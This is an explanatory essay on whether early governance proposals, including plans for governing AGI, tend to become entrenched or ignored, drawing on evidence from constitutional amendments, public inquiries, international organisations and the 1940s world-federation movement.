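# Are early governance proposals more often entrenched or ignored?

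## What is the worry about early proposals, and what is the opposite worry?

An advance governance proposal is a plan for rules or institutions written before the technology or situation it would govern has arrived. In the 1940s, diplomats and scientists wrote such plans for a world of many nuclear powers while only one country had nuclear weapons. Researchers are now writing them for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Post-AGI governance means the laws, agreements and institutions that would apply once AGI exists.

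One worry about early governance proposals is that they may become entrenched while still immature. A government in a hurry could adopt a half-formed draft, and once other arrangements depend on it, nobody could replace it, even after its writers had learned better. The opposite worry is that proposals will be ignored. On this view, the first worry flatters the writers, because governments pass over most drafts, including good ones, and a careful plan is more likely to have few readers and no effect.

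Some people object that theories of ideal AI governance are dangerous. *What if AI development goes well* traces this objection back to liberal thinkers of the Cold War, who distrusted utopian thought because they associated it with socialism and the Soviet Union.

### Why anyone would draft rules now

Much of the urgency comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems, which speed up the research further. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. They get the second figure by multiplying two trends. Each year, running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. While AI does little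 of the research, its faster growth has little effect on total research effort, but once AI effort matches human effort, it soon far exceeds it. On their model, a 600-fold rise in the total over ten years would produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, though they acknowledge that the trends may stop before then.

Human deliberation would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if events since 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

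One could wait, build a safe AI far more capable than people, and ask it to design the institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, including nanotechnology. They reject it where a decision will come before that help is available, or where the chance to influence it will end early. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate. Rivals may agree to share power only while neither knows who will come out ahead, which favors making binding agreements before AGI. Precedents also last. The most recent major agreement on outer space had stood effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected new ones by about 2027, so a norm on asteroid mining could carry over into a period when it mattered far more.

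If an early norm is worth having because later governments will struggle to change it, a bad one is dangerous for the same reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognize this risk. They prefer measures that improve decision-making in general, and for space they suggest norms that could be temporary or take effect only after some trigger.

### How a draft could become fixed

The case for an outsider's influence is that leaders negotiating in an AI crisis would be confused, short of time and preoccupied with their rivals. Instead of writing their own principles, they might borrow language from an available text, such as a published charter or the written principles that a company trains its model to follow. A public text can also become a focal point, which each side settles on because it expects the other to.

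There is some precedent for early proposals having influence. The first Geneva Convention grew out of a book by Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who had come upon the aftermath of a battle. A committee of five took up the book's concrete proposals and organised an international conference. The *Federalist Papers*, which often appear in the same argument, are weaker evidence because they were written to win ratification of the US Constitution after the Philadelphia convention had finished drafting it.

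The favourite example of haste is the Treaty of Tordesillas. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and fifteen months later, on 7 June 1494, Spain and Portugal signed a treaty dividing the non-Christian world between them. They had little more to go on than the reports of that one voyage, and there was no consensus that Columbus had found a new continent. He insisted until his death that it was Asia. The two countries started from a papal bull, *Inter caetera*, which had already drawn a dividing line. According to the introduction to *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494*, King John of Portugal persuaded the Spanish crown to move the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. The change gave Portugal a claim to Brazil, which Pedro Álvares Cabral reached only in 1500.

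Spain and Portugal largely respected the treaty, though loosely. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, the text specified neither the island from which to measure the dividing line nor the length of a league. It left both to a joint voyage that never took place. Spain did not resist when the Portuguese expanded westward across the line, and between 1580 and 1640, when one king ruled both countries, the line had no practical effect. The two crowns expressly abandoned it in the 1750 Treaty of Madrid.

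Other powers never accepted the Treaty of Tordesillas. History Skills' *The Treaty of Tordesillas* gives the examples of the English in Virginia, the French in Canada and Louisiana, and the Dutch in the East Indies. Spain needed force to hold outsiders to the division. In 1568 a Spanish fleet attacked John Hawkins's English ships at San Juan de Ulúa, in Mexico, after trade that Spain considered a breach of the treaty and England did not.

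So Tordesillas supports a narrower claim than people usually draw from it. A hasty agreement based on little knowledge can last for generations between the parties who signed it, yet fail wherever someone strong enough wants to cross the line. Brazilians, for example, speak Portuguese partly because of the line and partly because settlers ignored it. A pope and two crowns supplied the text, so the treaty was also not an outsider's plan.

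Some writers think AGI would make early choices much harder to reverse than any in that history. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI will make it technologically feasible to build very long-lived institutions, and that many features of society could then stay stable for millions or even trillions of years. One mechanism, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is copying. Constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy the words unchanged, and with AI a regime could copy its loyal officials as well. These claims are about what would become possible, and no historical record can test them directly. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends ending the period of acute danger, and the time pressure that comes with it, before making any lasting decision.

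Dean Ball, a co-author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has the same fear about ordinary regulation. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he worried that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" by regulating before anyone understands the technology or its economics.

### The case that early drafts miss

Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects a gap, probably of years, between the wide deployment of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. He argues that policy for superintelligence will be politically viable or well informed only in that gap, because voters will care by then and researchers will know more about what is coming. A plan written sooner is a guess about systems, risks and governments that nobody can yet describe. In his judgement, earlier attempts at specific superintelligence policies took up a large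 share of outsiders' attention, invited misinterpretation and "turned out mostly inapplicable".

He names none of the proposals he has in mind, so this is a practitioner's judgment rather than a count. It also differs from saying that the proposals were ignored, because a draft that influences how outsiders see a whole field has had an effect, though not the one its author wanted.

Leicht objects to detailed rules for unknown systems. He would rather prepare for later decisions by working on job losses, other countries' access to advanced AI, and government competence. He values starting this work early. On jobs, for example, he thinks it matters a great deal who first suggests sound measures, before the subject becomes politicised.

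A blunter version of the complaint is that nobody may have a reason to carry a plan out. Even if a small group of researchers worked out how to combine everyone's preferences into one fair decision procedure, governments would probably ignore it, as they already ignore plenty of schemes that look excellent on paper. A new technology can spread because firms profit from it and states gain power from it, but a new decision procedure may offer neither profit nor power to the people who would have to put it in place.

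*The current bottleneck is political will*, a forum post of 2026, identifies the same shortage. Its author thinks that Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, opened a brief policy window, in which decision-makers will consider plans they would otherwise pass over. But he thinks policymakers are worried about the wrong risks. He runs a think tank that does this kind of persuasion, and tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

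### Acting too early and acting too late

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) try to take both warnings seriously. They write in a preview version that a government that acts too early, on incomplete information, may stifle innovation or lock in poorly designed rules, but that if it waits too long, it may lose the chance for meaningful governance.

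Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect and that governments have a terrible record of predicting technology. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 tried to get ahead of home taping, but the arrival of personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI safety, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model of its leading system. Changing the bill's figure would have required a new bill. Earlier drafts had left the definition easier to update, and Winter and Bullock suspect that the fixed sum was added to reassure start-ups, in which case the bill was made more rigid partly to win support. They expect the same trouble from a simple compute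 threshold, a rule that applies to an AI model once its training has used more than a stated number of calculations.

The taping act and SB 1047 both show how quickly a drafter's guess can go wrong. Neither is a clear case of harm from a rule nobody could remove, because the taping act lost its relevance and the governor vetoed SB 1047. Judging whether a wrong guess then stays in place and does damage requires other cases.

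On the second half, Winter and Bullock stress lead times. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late. They therefore want governments to hold off on restrictive rules and build capacity through reporting duties for AI developers, protection for whistleblowers, official testing of models, and definitions that an agency can update. Bullock (2026) restates the argument and concedes that a libertarian may see this as giving the government powers and promising that it won't imagine problems to use them on, while people who want strict rules now will find it too weak. One might add that governments would also have to design the testing agency, with its budget and legal powers, early on, so the strategy makes early mistakes less harmful but does not eliminate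 them.

The time spent on a proposal doesn't settle whether it is early, either. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on the future of European AI governance, one expert remarked that the EU's AI Act took several years to draft and many people still thought it rushed and premature. Waiting for full understanding is no safer. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems can do and the consequences, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

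### Terms, and five possible outcomes

Much of the disagreement comes from using "adopted" and "ignored" loosely. Here, a proposal is adopted when a body with authority (a state, legislature, international organisation or company) puts it, or a recognisable part of it, into force. An adopted proposal is entrenched when it stays in force mainly because it is hard to change, even after its assumptions have failed or better options exist. A rival proposal is a different worked-out plan for the same problem, available to decision-makers at the same time.

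A proposal can end in one of five ways:

1. Forgotten: no body with authority ever takes it up.
2. Debated and dropped: officials or legislators discuss it, then reject it or let it lapse.
3. Partial survival: the plan fails, but a component or its way of framing the problem reappears in something that a body with authority adopts later.
4. Adopted and later revised: it comes into force, and the responsible body amends, replaces or repeals it.
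5. Adopted and entrenched: it comes into force and stays there past its usefulness because change is too difficult.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer publishes a plan in 1990 for governing delivery drones, including a rule that a human pilot must keep every drone in sight. By 2000 no government has used it, and a historian writing that year would call it forgotten. In 2012 a drone strikes an airliner, and a transport ministry with three weeks to produce a law copies the engineer's text. The historian's description was accurate in 2000 but no longer held after 2012, so any claim that a proposal was ignored needs a date.

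By 2018 the drones' sensors monitor the sky better than any pilot. If parliament drops the line-of-sight rule by an ordinary vote, the plan was adopted and later revised. Suppose instead that the ministry had written the rule into a treaty among forty states, which can be amended only unanimously, and one state refuses because its licensed pilots depend on the rule for their income. The same rule, adopted in the same panic, is now entrenched. If the sensors had never improved, the rule might still stand in 2030 simply because it worked, so long life alone doesn't show entrenchment. The test that separates revision from entrenchment comes only when a rule stops doing its job.

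The two warnings concern different steps on this path. The chance that a proposal ends up entrenched is the chance that it is adopted multiplied by the chance that, once adopted, it outlasts its usefulness and cannot be shifted. Hypothetically, if governments adopted one draft in twenty and half of those became entrenched, one draft in forty would end up entrenched. Real numbers would have to come from base rates, the share of comparable past cases that ended in a given way, and these depend on the reference class, the set of cases one chooses as comparable. Someone who compares plans for AGI with ordinary parliamentary bills will expect a different adoption rate from someone who compares them with draft constitutions for the world.

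## How often are proposals adopted, and how long do adopted ones last?

A direct answer would need a list of early governance proposals, chosen without regard to their outcomes, that records what happened to each. Good counts exist for proposed amendments to the US Constitution, the recommendations of public inquiries, and international organisations, but few of these began as plans for a situation that had not yet arisen. The counts can still show how widely outcomes vary and what makes a proposal more or less likely to succeed.

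The adoption rate is the share of proposals that are adopted, and the survival rate is the share of adopted proposals still in force after a given time. A count showing that most international organisations founded since 1815 still exist leaves out every organisation that was proposed but never founded, so it doesn't show that plans for such organisations tend to last.

### Amendments to the US Constitution

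The U.S. Senate counts approximately 11,985 proposals to amend the Constitution between 1789 and 3 January 2025. Twenty-seven succeeded, or about one in 440.

Nearly all the failures happened in Congress. An amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and then three-quarters of the states. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Amend the U.S. Constitution* (2024) lists only six amendments that Congress approved and the states failed to ratify. The states ratified the other 27 of the 33 that Congress sent them, or 82%. Because the adoption rate is close to zero when counted from introduction, any quoted rate needs to specify where the count starts.

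The 11,985 proposals also include many duplicates, so there were far fewer distinct ideas. The Senate warns that members often introduce identical resolutions on popular issues, and that limits on the number of cosponsors may have raised the total further. Abortion, the electoral college, the federal budget and term limits have come up repeatedly over the past fifty years. An idea introduced forty times without success counts as forty failures. The successes are clustered too, because the states ratified ten of the 27 together in 1791 as the Bill of Rights.

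A simple tally of failed amendments also hides large differences between them. In 1924 Congress endorsed an amendment that would have let it regulate child labor. The states never ratified it, but Congress passed a child labor law in 1938 under its existing powers and the Supreme Court upheld it, so the proposal's aim succeeded by another route. The country was lucky that the 1861 amendment failed, because it would have protected slavery from federal interference. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery four years later.

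The Twenty-seventh Amendment delays any change in Congress's pay until after the next election. Congress sent it to the states in 1789, but they did not finish ratifying it until 1992. Anyone counting failed amendments during those two hundred years would have been right to include it.

The United States has repealed only one of its 27 constitutional amendments. It ended Prohibition, which the states had ratified in 1919, in 1933. The other 26 remain in force, a survival rate of 96%, compared with an adoption rate of 0.2% for proposed amendments.

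### Recommendations from public inquiries

Governments take up the advice of public inquiries far more often. In 2013 Australia set up a royal commission, an inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, into how institutions had responded to child sexual abuse. The commission wanted to know what had become of earlier advice on the subject, and the Parenting Research Centre's *Implementation of recommendations arising from previous inquiries* (2015) tracks 288 recommendations from 67 inquiries. Governments had carried out 48% in full and 16% in part. They had not carried out 21%, and the researchers could not determine what happened to the other 14%.

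The commission used its legal powers to make each government report what it had done and hand over supporting documents. The researchers then rated a recommendation as implemented "in full" if the government had acted consistently with its directions, and "in part" if the government had carried out a significantly modified or incomplete version. More than seventy recommendations called for reviewing, amending or creating legislation, so two people with legal credentials compared the laws with what the inquiries had asked for.

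Senior staff at the commission chose the sample by picking recommendations they considered important, and the researchers could not obtain a more detailed rationale. This could bias the result either way, since important recommendations attract more attention but usually require more of governments. The evidence also came from the governments under scrutiny. The researchers did not examine whether the measures worked.

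Governments were still working on or considering 39% of the recommendations in that 21%, or about 8% of the whole sample. They had not carried out the other 13% or so and were not working on or considering them. Recommendations from older inquiries were more likely to be complete than those from recent ones, so the share carried out might well be higher if someone measured the same sample again today.

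Inquiries' recommendations about systems were the most likely to be implemented in full, while those calling for legislation were the most likely to be implemented only partly or not at all. By subject, recommendations on employment screening had the best record and those on child protection training had the worst. Governments that didn't act said they doubted the evidence, preferred another approach, lacked money, or had no authority over the bodies concerned. Sometimes other reforms or newer technology had made the recommendation redundant, which is a particular risk when drafting rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

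A later Australian study, *A return to the classics?* (Stark, Punter and Zarrabi, 2022), was gloomier. It tracked 444 recommendations from six federal inquiries, drew on interviews with people with an interest in each inquiry, and concluded that governments had not extensively implemented the recommendations of this century's federal royal commissions. The percentages in circulation come from an unsigned set of study notes on the paper, Knowt's *Royal Commissions in Australia*, in which the figures are 201 of the 444 implemented at least partly (45%) and 166 in full (37%). The notes' figures for each inquiry add up to 201 and 444, which makes a copying error less likely, but the percentages still deserve less trust than the paper's own conclusion.

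If the notes are right, the average implementation rate depends heavily on one inquiry into the building industry, which produced 212 of the 444 recommendations. Governments implemented only 38% of those. Two much smaller inquiries, with 5 and 38 recommendations, had all of theirs implemented. Governments implemented 45% of all recommendations, which is the better measure of how much advice gets used. The average rate per inquiry, about 60%, better shows how a typical inquiry fares.

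Knowt's notes also describe how a government can appear to adopt more than it does. After an inquiry into a failed home insulation scheme, Stark and colleagues found 49 recommendations in the final report. The government's response had six "action points", one of which matched nothing in the report. After the collapse of the insurer HIH, the government referred 29 of the inquiry's 61 recommendations to regulators, states and private bodies. The financial regulator carried out most of these, but the ones sent to the states, the stock exchange and the accounting standard-setters were not carried out.

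The share of proposals counted as adopted can vary widely with the threshold for calling one "done". Australia's royal commission into aged care made 148 recommendations in 2021. Pearls and Irritations' *Why Royal Commissions so often fail to deliver reform* reports that in May 2025 the Inspector-General of Aged Care counted 13 as finalised, 54 as substantially progressed, 53 as partly progressed and 10 as not begun. Of the 130 recommendations in that count, the government had finished 10%, had finished or substantially progressed 52%, and had at least started 92%. According to the Inspector-General's *Summary of the 2025 progress report on the implementation of the recommendations* (2025), change on this scale is slow, and nobody could realistically have expected all 148 to be complete by the start of 2025.

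Follow-up on inquiry recommendations is unusual. *Do Public Inquiries Matter?*, the University of Queensland's description of a research project led by Stark, says that social scientists have studied how inquiries work but neglected whether anyone acts on their recommendations. In Britain, the Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* says that the government doesn't have to act on an inquiry's report or explain why it rejects a recommendation. Nobody systematically checks whether the government carries out the recommendations it accepts, and the inquiry itself ceases to exist once it reports. Stark testified in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) that ministers don't need to kill off recommendations, because in a busy public sector "they simply wither on the vine".

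### Why the adoption rates are so far apart

The adoption rate was 0.2% for constitutional amendments and 64% for the child protection recommendations, roughly a 300-fold difference. It would be odd to average the two or to treat either as the rate at which governments generally accept ideas.

Much of the gap comes from who makes the proposals. A member of Congress can introduce an amendment with almost no money or effort, and may do so only to show voters where he or she stands. An inquiry is expensive, and a government usually appoints it and writes its terms of reference. By the time it reports, ministers have already told the public that the problem matters. Many bad or hopeless ideas have also been dropped before the inquiry's recommendations are counted, just as they have by the time Congress passes an amendment.

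Adoption also depends on who must approve a proposal. A US constitutional amendment now needs supermajorities in Congress and then ratification by 38 states, while many inquiry recommendations need only one department to change its procedures. The Uniform Law Commission drafts model laws and offers them to every US state. Each legislature decides for itself, so the same text can be law in forty states and ignored in ten. Such a draft could be counted as adopted once a single state, a majority or all of them have enacted it. Counting any state's enactment gives a much higher adoption rate than requiring uniformity, which was the purpose of the draft.

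Proposals also differ in how much change they call for. Knowt's notes attribute the success of an inquiry into equine influenza partly to its modest, specific recommendations about horse quarantine, and partly to an independent expert who reported regularly on whether the government was carrying them out. People in the field thought the results were good, but few would say they transformed Australian government. A high adoption rate can mean only that the proposals were limited to things the government was willing to do.

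Plans for advanced AI don't fit neatly into any of these classes. An essay proposing that states pool control of AGI resembles a proposed constitutional amendment, in that it is easy to write but needs many powerful bodies to agree. Its author usually has less standing than a member of Congress, so even 0.2% might be too high an estimate of its chance of adoption. A testing procedure that a ministry has asked for resembles an inquiry recommendation, and a company can adopt a policy without a vote. Early AI governance proposals therefore vary too much for a single adoption rate to be useful, and the sensible comparison depends on the proposal.

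Adoption rates are also harder to interpret for proposals made in advance. An inquiry into child abuse responds to something that has already happened, so a government that does nothing has passed up a chance to act. A government that does nothing about an AGI plan before AGI exists may have rejected the plan or may just not need it yet. A low adoption rate for advance proposals would include both cases, and only a later count could separate them.

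### How long international organisations last

The best survival data concern international organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) covers the 561 intergovernmental organisations she could identify that states had founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended, although many scholars had assumed that such organisations almost never end.

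The organisations that died lasted 23 years on average. About 22% of them died within ten years of founding and 51% within twenty. Members formally dissolved some, and others faded away. An organisation counted as dead if it had shown no activity for more than ten years, whether or not it still existed on paper.

The 39% understates the chance that an organisation will eventually end, because it includes recent ones, such as those founded in 2005, which had only ten years in which to fail. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 13 (54%) had ended by 2015. The average age at which organisations ended understates how long they last, because it leaves out those still running, including some founded in the 1860s and 1870s.

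To deal with this, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model. The hazard is the rate at which organisations that have reached a given age end, so a young organisation adds data for the years it has existed, and no one has to guess how long it will last. The standard form is h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx), where h₀(t) is the hazard at age t for a baseline group, x is a feature such as region or purpose, and exp(β) is the factor by which that feature multiplies the hazard.

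Organisations with worldwide membership ended at the lowest rate. The rate was about seven times as high for European organisations and about six times as high for African and American ones. These ratios compare rates, not the number of organisations that ended. Two world wars and the Great Depression account for much of the European figure. In the 1930s, 78% of Europe's organisations ended, compared with 25% worldwide.

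Hazards also varied by purpose. Technical and scientific organisations had some of the lowest and security organisations had the highest, although the security result was statistically significant only when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treated an organisation with a successor as having survived. Organisations with more members also lasted longer, but she warns that cause and effect are hard to separate, because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them.

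The First World War provides a check on these patterns. Of the 47 organisations that existed when it began, 31 were still working after 1929. The survivors had on average twice as many members as those that ended, and most had a technical purpose and a wide geographical reach. The International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union were among them and still exist.

The risk of an organisation ending was greatest in its first three decades, then fell, and the survival rate levelled off at around fifty years. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that older organisations have built up expertise, and that governments and others have adapted their own practices to them, which is the kind of mechanism people worry about when they worry about entrenchment. Another possible explanation is that organisations that were fragile from the start ended early, leaving mostly sturdy ones at fifty,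 even if no single organisation became safer with age. Her model includes features such as region and purpose, but no direct measure of how useful an organisation was.

The dataset leaves out bodies created by other international organisations. Those bodies ended at a significantly higher rate in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to earlier research she cites. The dataset also leaves out treaties with no permanent organisation behind them, such as Tordesillas, so its survival rate doesn't necessarily apply to rules or norms.

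### Why survival isn't entrenchment

Organisations can survive because they are still useful, so the 61% survival rate doesn't show how many became entrenched. The Universal Postal Union, for example, has lasted because people still send letters and parcels abroad, and states still need common rules for handling them. The survival figures include both organisations like this and ones that have outlasted their usefulness, without distinguishing between them.

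Some organisations lasted because states changed them. The commissions that controlled navigation on the Danube and the Rhine both survived the First World War. The victors removed Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey from the Danube Commission, and moved the Rhine Commission's headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg. The commissions' useful powers and expertise probably helped them survive, but they were not locked in, since the victors could reorganise them so thoroughly.

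Other organisations lasted but did very little. The political scientist Julia Gray, whose work Eilstrup-Sangiovanni discusses, sorts international organisations into the living, the dead and the "zombies", which still exist in name but are barely active. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994, after Libya refused to take over the presidency, and resumed activity in 2012. An international conference on railway standards formally survived the First World War, but France and Germany were fighting for control of it, and it was practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. An organisation that never meets constrains hardly anyone, so counting these cases as successful or entrenched would overstate what they achieved and how much power they had.

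The reverse mistake is to assume that an organisation's rules always end when it does. In 28% of the deaths, a successor organisation took over, and in another 19% the organisation merged with or was absorbed by another. A small body founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs collapsed during the First World War, and its intended functions eventually passed to the World Health Organization. A bad rule might similarly outlive the body that first adopted it.

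Theories of international cooperation do give reasons to expect entrenchment. Negotiating a new institution takes a lot of effort, so states may put up with a mediocre one. Members learn how to use it, and other people make plans that depend on it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni accepts that these forces exist, and her finding about age is consistent with them. But she also finds that states often prefer creating a new organisation to reforming an old one. States may therefore be able to leave a badly designed institution behind even when they can't agree to amend it, though this is difficult and may take a crisis.

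The US Constitution shows why a high survival rate is hard to interpret. Of its 27 amendments, 26 (96%) remain in force, but repealing one takes another amendment, with the same supermajorities. The 26 may have lasted because most Americans approve of them or because a minority can block repeal, and the survival rate would be the same in either case. Prohibition was repealed after only 14 years, so repeal is difficult but possible.

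A better test would look for repeated, widely supported attempts to change a rule. The electoral college dates from the original Constitution, and the Congressional Research Service lists it among the most frequent subjects of proposed amendments over the past fifty years. Many of the failed proposals in the amendment count were therefore attempts to change existing rules, so the count shows how hard the old text is to change as well as how rarely new proposals succeed.

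Rules that are hard to adopt are often hard to remove, and a department that can adopt a recommendation by changing its procedures can usually drop it the same way. Combining an adoption rate from one class of proposal with a survival rate from another would therefore describe a kind of proposal that doesn't exist, which makes it hard to settle with a pair of percentages whether early proposals are more often entrenched or ignored.

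### The plans that nobody remembers

Constitutional amendments are especially useful as data because Congress keeps records of the proposals that failed. The National Archives' *Amending America* is a public dataset of more than 11,000 amendments introduced between 1787 and 2014, including thousands that have been forgotten. However, the U.S. Senate says that poor indexing in the early Congresses may obscure the true total.

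Nobody keeps a register like that for pamphlets, essays and private schemes. People hear about Henry Dunant because the Geneva Convention followed his book. If it hadn't, his proposal might now be one of the many known only to specialists. Anyone who lists early proposals from memory will therefore include too many successes.

The error can be large. Suppose outsiders wrote 200 plans for governing some technology and governments adopted 10 of them. A historian finds all 10, because each left a law or an institution behind, but finds only 40 of the 190 that failed. The historian's list has 50 plans and an adoption rate of 20%, when the true rate was 5%.

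Partial survival, by contrast, can make adoption look rarer than it is. An official may borrow a phrase or mechanism from a plan without saying, or even knowing, where it came from, so the plan looks forgotten although part of it is in force. Tracing such borrowings takes archival work, and the result is often a matter of judgement, since two people can arrive at the same obvious idea independently.

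Well-known examples of entrenchment are selected in a similar way. A bad rule becomes a famous warning if it stays in force for a century, but not if a legislature quietly fixes it after three years. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes a related complaint that scholars wrote a great deal about why NATO survived the Cold War but very little comparing it with alliances that had dissolved once the threat receded. Scholars who study only the survivors can't tell whether the features they admire were also present in the alliances that ended.

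The remedy is to start from a list made before the outcomes were known. Edith Wynner and Georgia Lloyd's *Searchlight on Peace Plans*, published in 1944, is a promising source for plans to reorganise the world. It catalogues several centuries of proposals for uniting nations, including many that no government ever took up. A researcher could record who wrote each plan and for whom, then check what had become of it at fixed intervals, such as twenty and fifty years after it appeared. Wynner and Lloyd campaigned for world government, so the researcher would need to check their choice of plans against other bibliographies. The older plans had also had centuries to fail by 1944, while the newest could not be put into effect until the war ended.

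## What became of the world-government plans of the 1940s?

Edith Wynner and Georgia Lloyd's 1944 catalogue of peace plans appeared just before such plans reached their largest audience. From the late 1930s to the early 1950s, lawyers, scientists, writers and politicians campaigned for a world federation. In a federation, member states keep their own governments but give certain powers to a common one, which can make laws that bind individuals. In a confederation, the members stay sovereign and usually act only when all agree. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had set up to prevent another, was a confederation, and by 1939 it had failed.

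The federalists' favourite precedent was the US Constitution of 1787, which replaced a weak league of thirteen states with a federal government. In *The Politics of World Federation*, a sympathetic history of the movement, Baratta (2004) finds that the federalists disagreed over who could join, how to share out seats, how much power states should hand over, and how to move from sovereign states to a world federation.

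### What the plans proposed

The American journalist Clarence Streit published *Union Now* in 1939, and it became an international best-seller. He wanted fifteen leading democracies to form a union with a common citizenship and a legislature with seats allotted by population. He was willing to give the union wide powers because its members would already agree on liberty and responsible government. Other countries would have no say in it until they became democracies and joined.

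Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) also reached a mass readership, partly because *Reader's Digest* serialised it. The book criticised the nation-state more than it designed a replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Reves blamed nation-states for diverting money from important needs, prolonging mistrust and building the machinery that eventually produces war.

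A committee at the University of Chicago, led by the university's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, and a professor of literature, Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, wrote a complete constitution. It met from November 1945 to July 1947 and published its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* in March 1948. Under the draft, voters in nine regions would choose electoral colleges, which would meet together to elect 99 representatives, so that each representative would in principle answer to the whole world.

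This Federal Republic of the World would command its own armed forces, limit national armies, collect taxes, issue money through a central bank, regulate trade and migration, and make final decisions on borders, according to *A History of Global Governance* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020). Borgese argued that a world government with powers over security alone would be a police state. He thought injustice was the root cause of the crisis, so the federation needed the means to correct it.

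Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer who had long advised presidents, thought states would hand over only the minimum powers needed to keep the peace, and could add more by amendment once the federation had earned their trust. In October 1945, two months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, he and the former Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts hosted a conference of 48 prominent people in Dublin, New Hampshire. The conference called for a world federal government with control of the bomb.

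Clark later worked out the details with Louis Sohn, a Harvard international lawyer, in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), written as a revision of the UN Charter. Their General Assembly would have 625 representatives. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and India would have 30 each, together just under a fifth of the seats. Medium-sized powers such as Britain and France would have 16, smaller nations 8, and so on down to 1 for the smallest. Voters would elect the representatives wherever possible, but Clark and Sohn were willing to accept appointees of monarchs or communist parties.

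Streit would have rejected that concession, because he thought a common government couldn't work without common values. Clark's side answered that the bomb left no time to wait for every country to become democratic, and that a union without the Soviet Union could not control Soviet weapons.

### How much support they had

The main American organisation, United World Federalists, peaked at 47,000 members in 1949, according to Baratta. *JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley 2014) gives a similar figure of nearly 50,000, in 720 chapters. The movement's international umbrella body reported 151,000 individual members in 22 countries in 1950. Both were smaller than the British society that supported the League of Nations, which had 407,000 members in 1931.

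The federalists had more influence in Congress than their numbers would suggest. House Concurrent Resolution 64 of 1949 declared that US foreign policy should seek to develop the United Nations into "a world federation, open to all nations", with powers limited to keeping the peace. John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford were among the sponsors.

Accounts differ on the number of sponsors. Baratta gives 111 in the House alone. Wofford and Daley, who both campaigned for world federation, count 91 in the House and 21 in the Senate, and Lopez-Claros and colleagues give 111 without saying which chamber. The total for both houses was probably 111 or 112, in which case about a fifth of each house signed. The resolution would only have expressed the sense of Congress, so signing it did not commit anyone to giving anything up.

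More than half of the state legislatures also passed resolutions in favour of some form of world federation between 1941 and 1951, according to Wofford and Daley. One of the stronger versions called for a US constitutional amendment that would let the country join a world government. Six states had passed that version by March 1950, according to *World Federalists Support State Bill*, the Harvard Crimson's report of a hearing in Massachusetts. None of the state resolutions could bind the federal government, and a later legislature could rescind one as easily as it had been passed.

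### Why the movement collapsed

Official interest peaked before the popular movement did. Baratta thinks the United States came closest to supporting world federation during the State Department's postwar planning in 1942–43 and the 1946 negotiations over the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, argues that the Baruch Plan's failure in late 1946 signalled the end of hopes for world government, because no state would trust one while other countries had atomic bombs or could soon build them. If he is right, the federalists did most of their recruiting after their best chance had passed, since United World Federalists formed in February 1947.

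The Cold War damaged both versions of the plan. A universal federation needed the Soviet Union to join, but Soviet leaders regarded every Western proposal as an attempt to impose American capitalism on the world. Streit's union of democracies did not need Soviet consent, but Soviet leaders condemned it as a way to strengthen the anti-communist bloc.

American federalists also faced suspicion at home. At the Massachusetts hearing in 1950, a Marine veterans' group called them traitors, although the legislators in charge seemed sympathetic. Some of this hostility predated the anti-communism of those years. In 1945, many people thought the Dublin conference was disloyal for attacking the United Nations so soon after its founding.

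The Korean War, which broke out in June 1950, ended what was left of the campaign. Henry Usborne, a British member of parliament, had been organising unofficial elections to a "peoples' convention", which was to meet in Geneva that December and draft a world constitution without waiting for governments. His plan failed, and so did United World Federalists' attempt the same year to amend the US Constitution, as nearly all such attempts do.

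The Korean War can't explain the US Senate's reluctance, though, because the Senate held its hearings a few months before the war began. John Hickerson of the State Department asked whether Americans were ready for their representatives to be a minority in such a union's parliament. According to Time, the senators came to feel like "bewildered home builders who had listened to too many architects". They indicated that they would settle for a resolution renewing support for the United Nations, which already existed and required much less of them.

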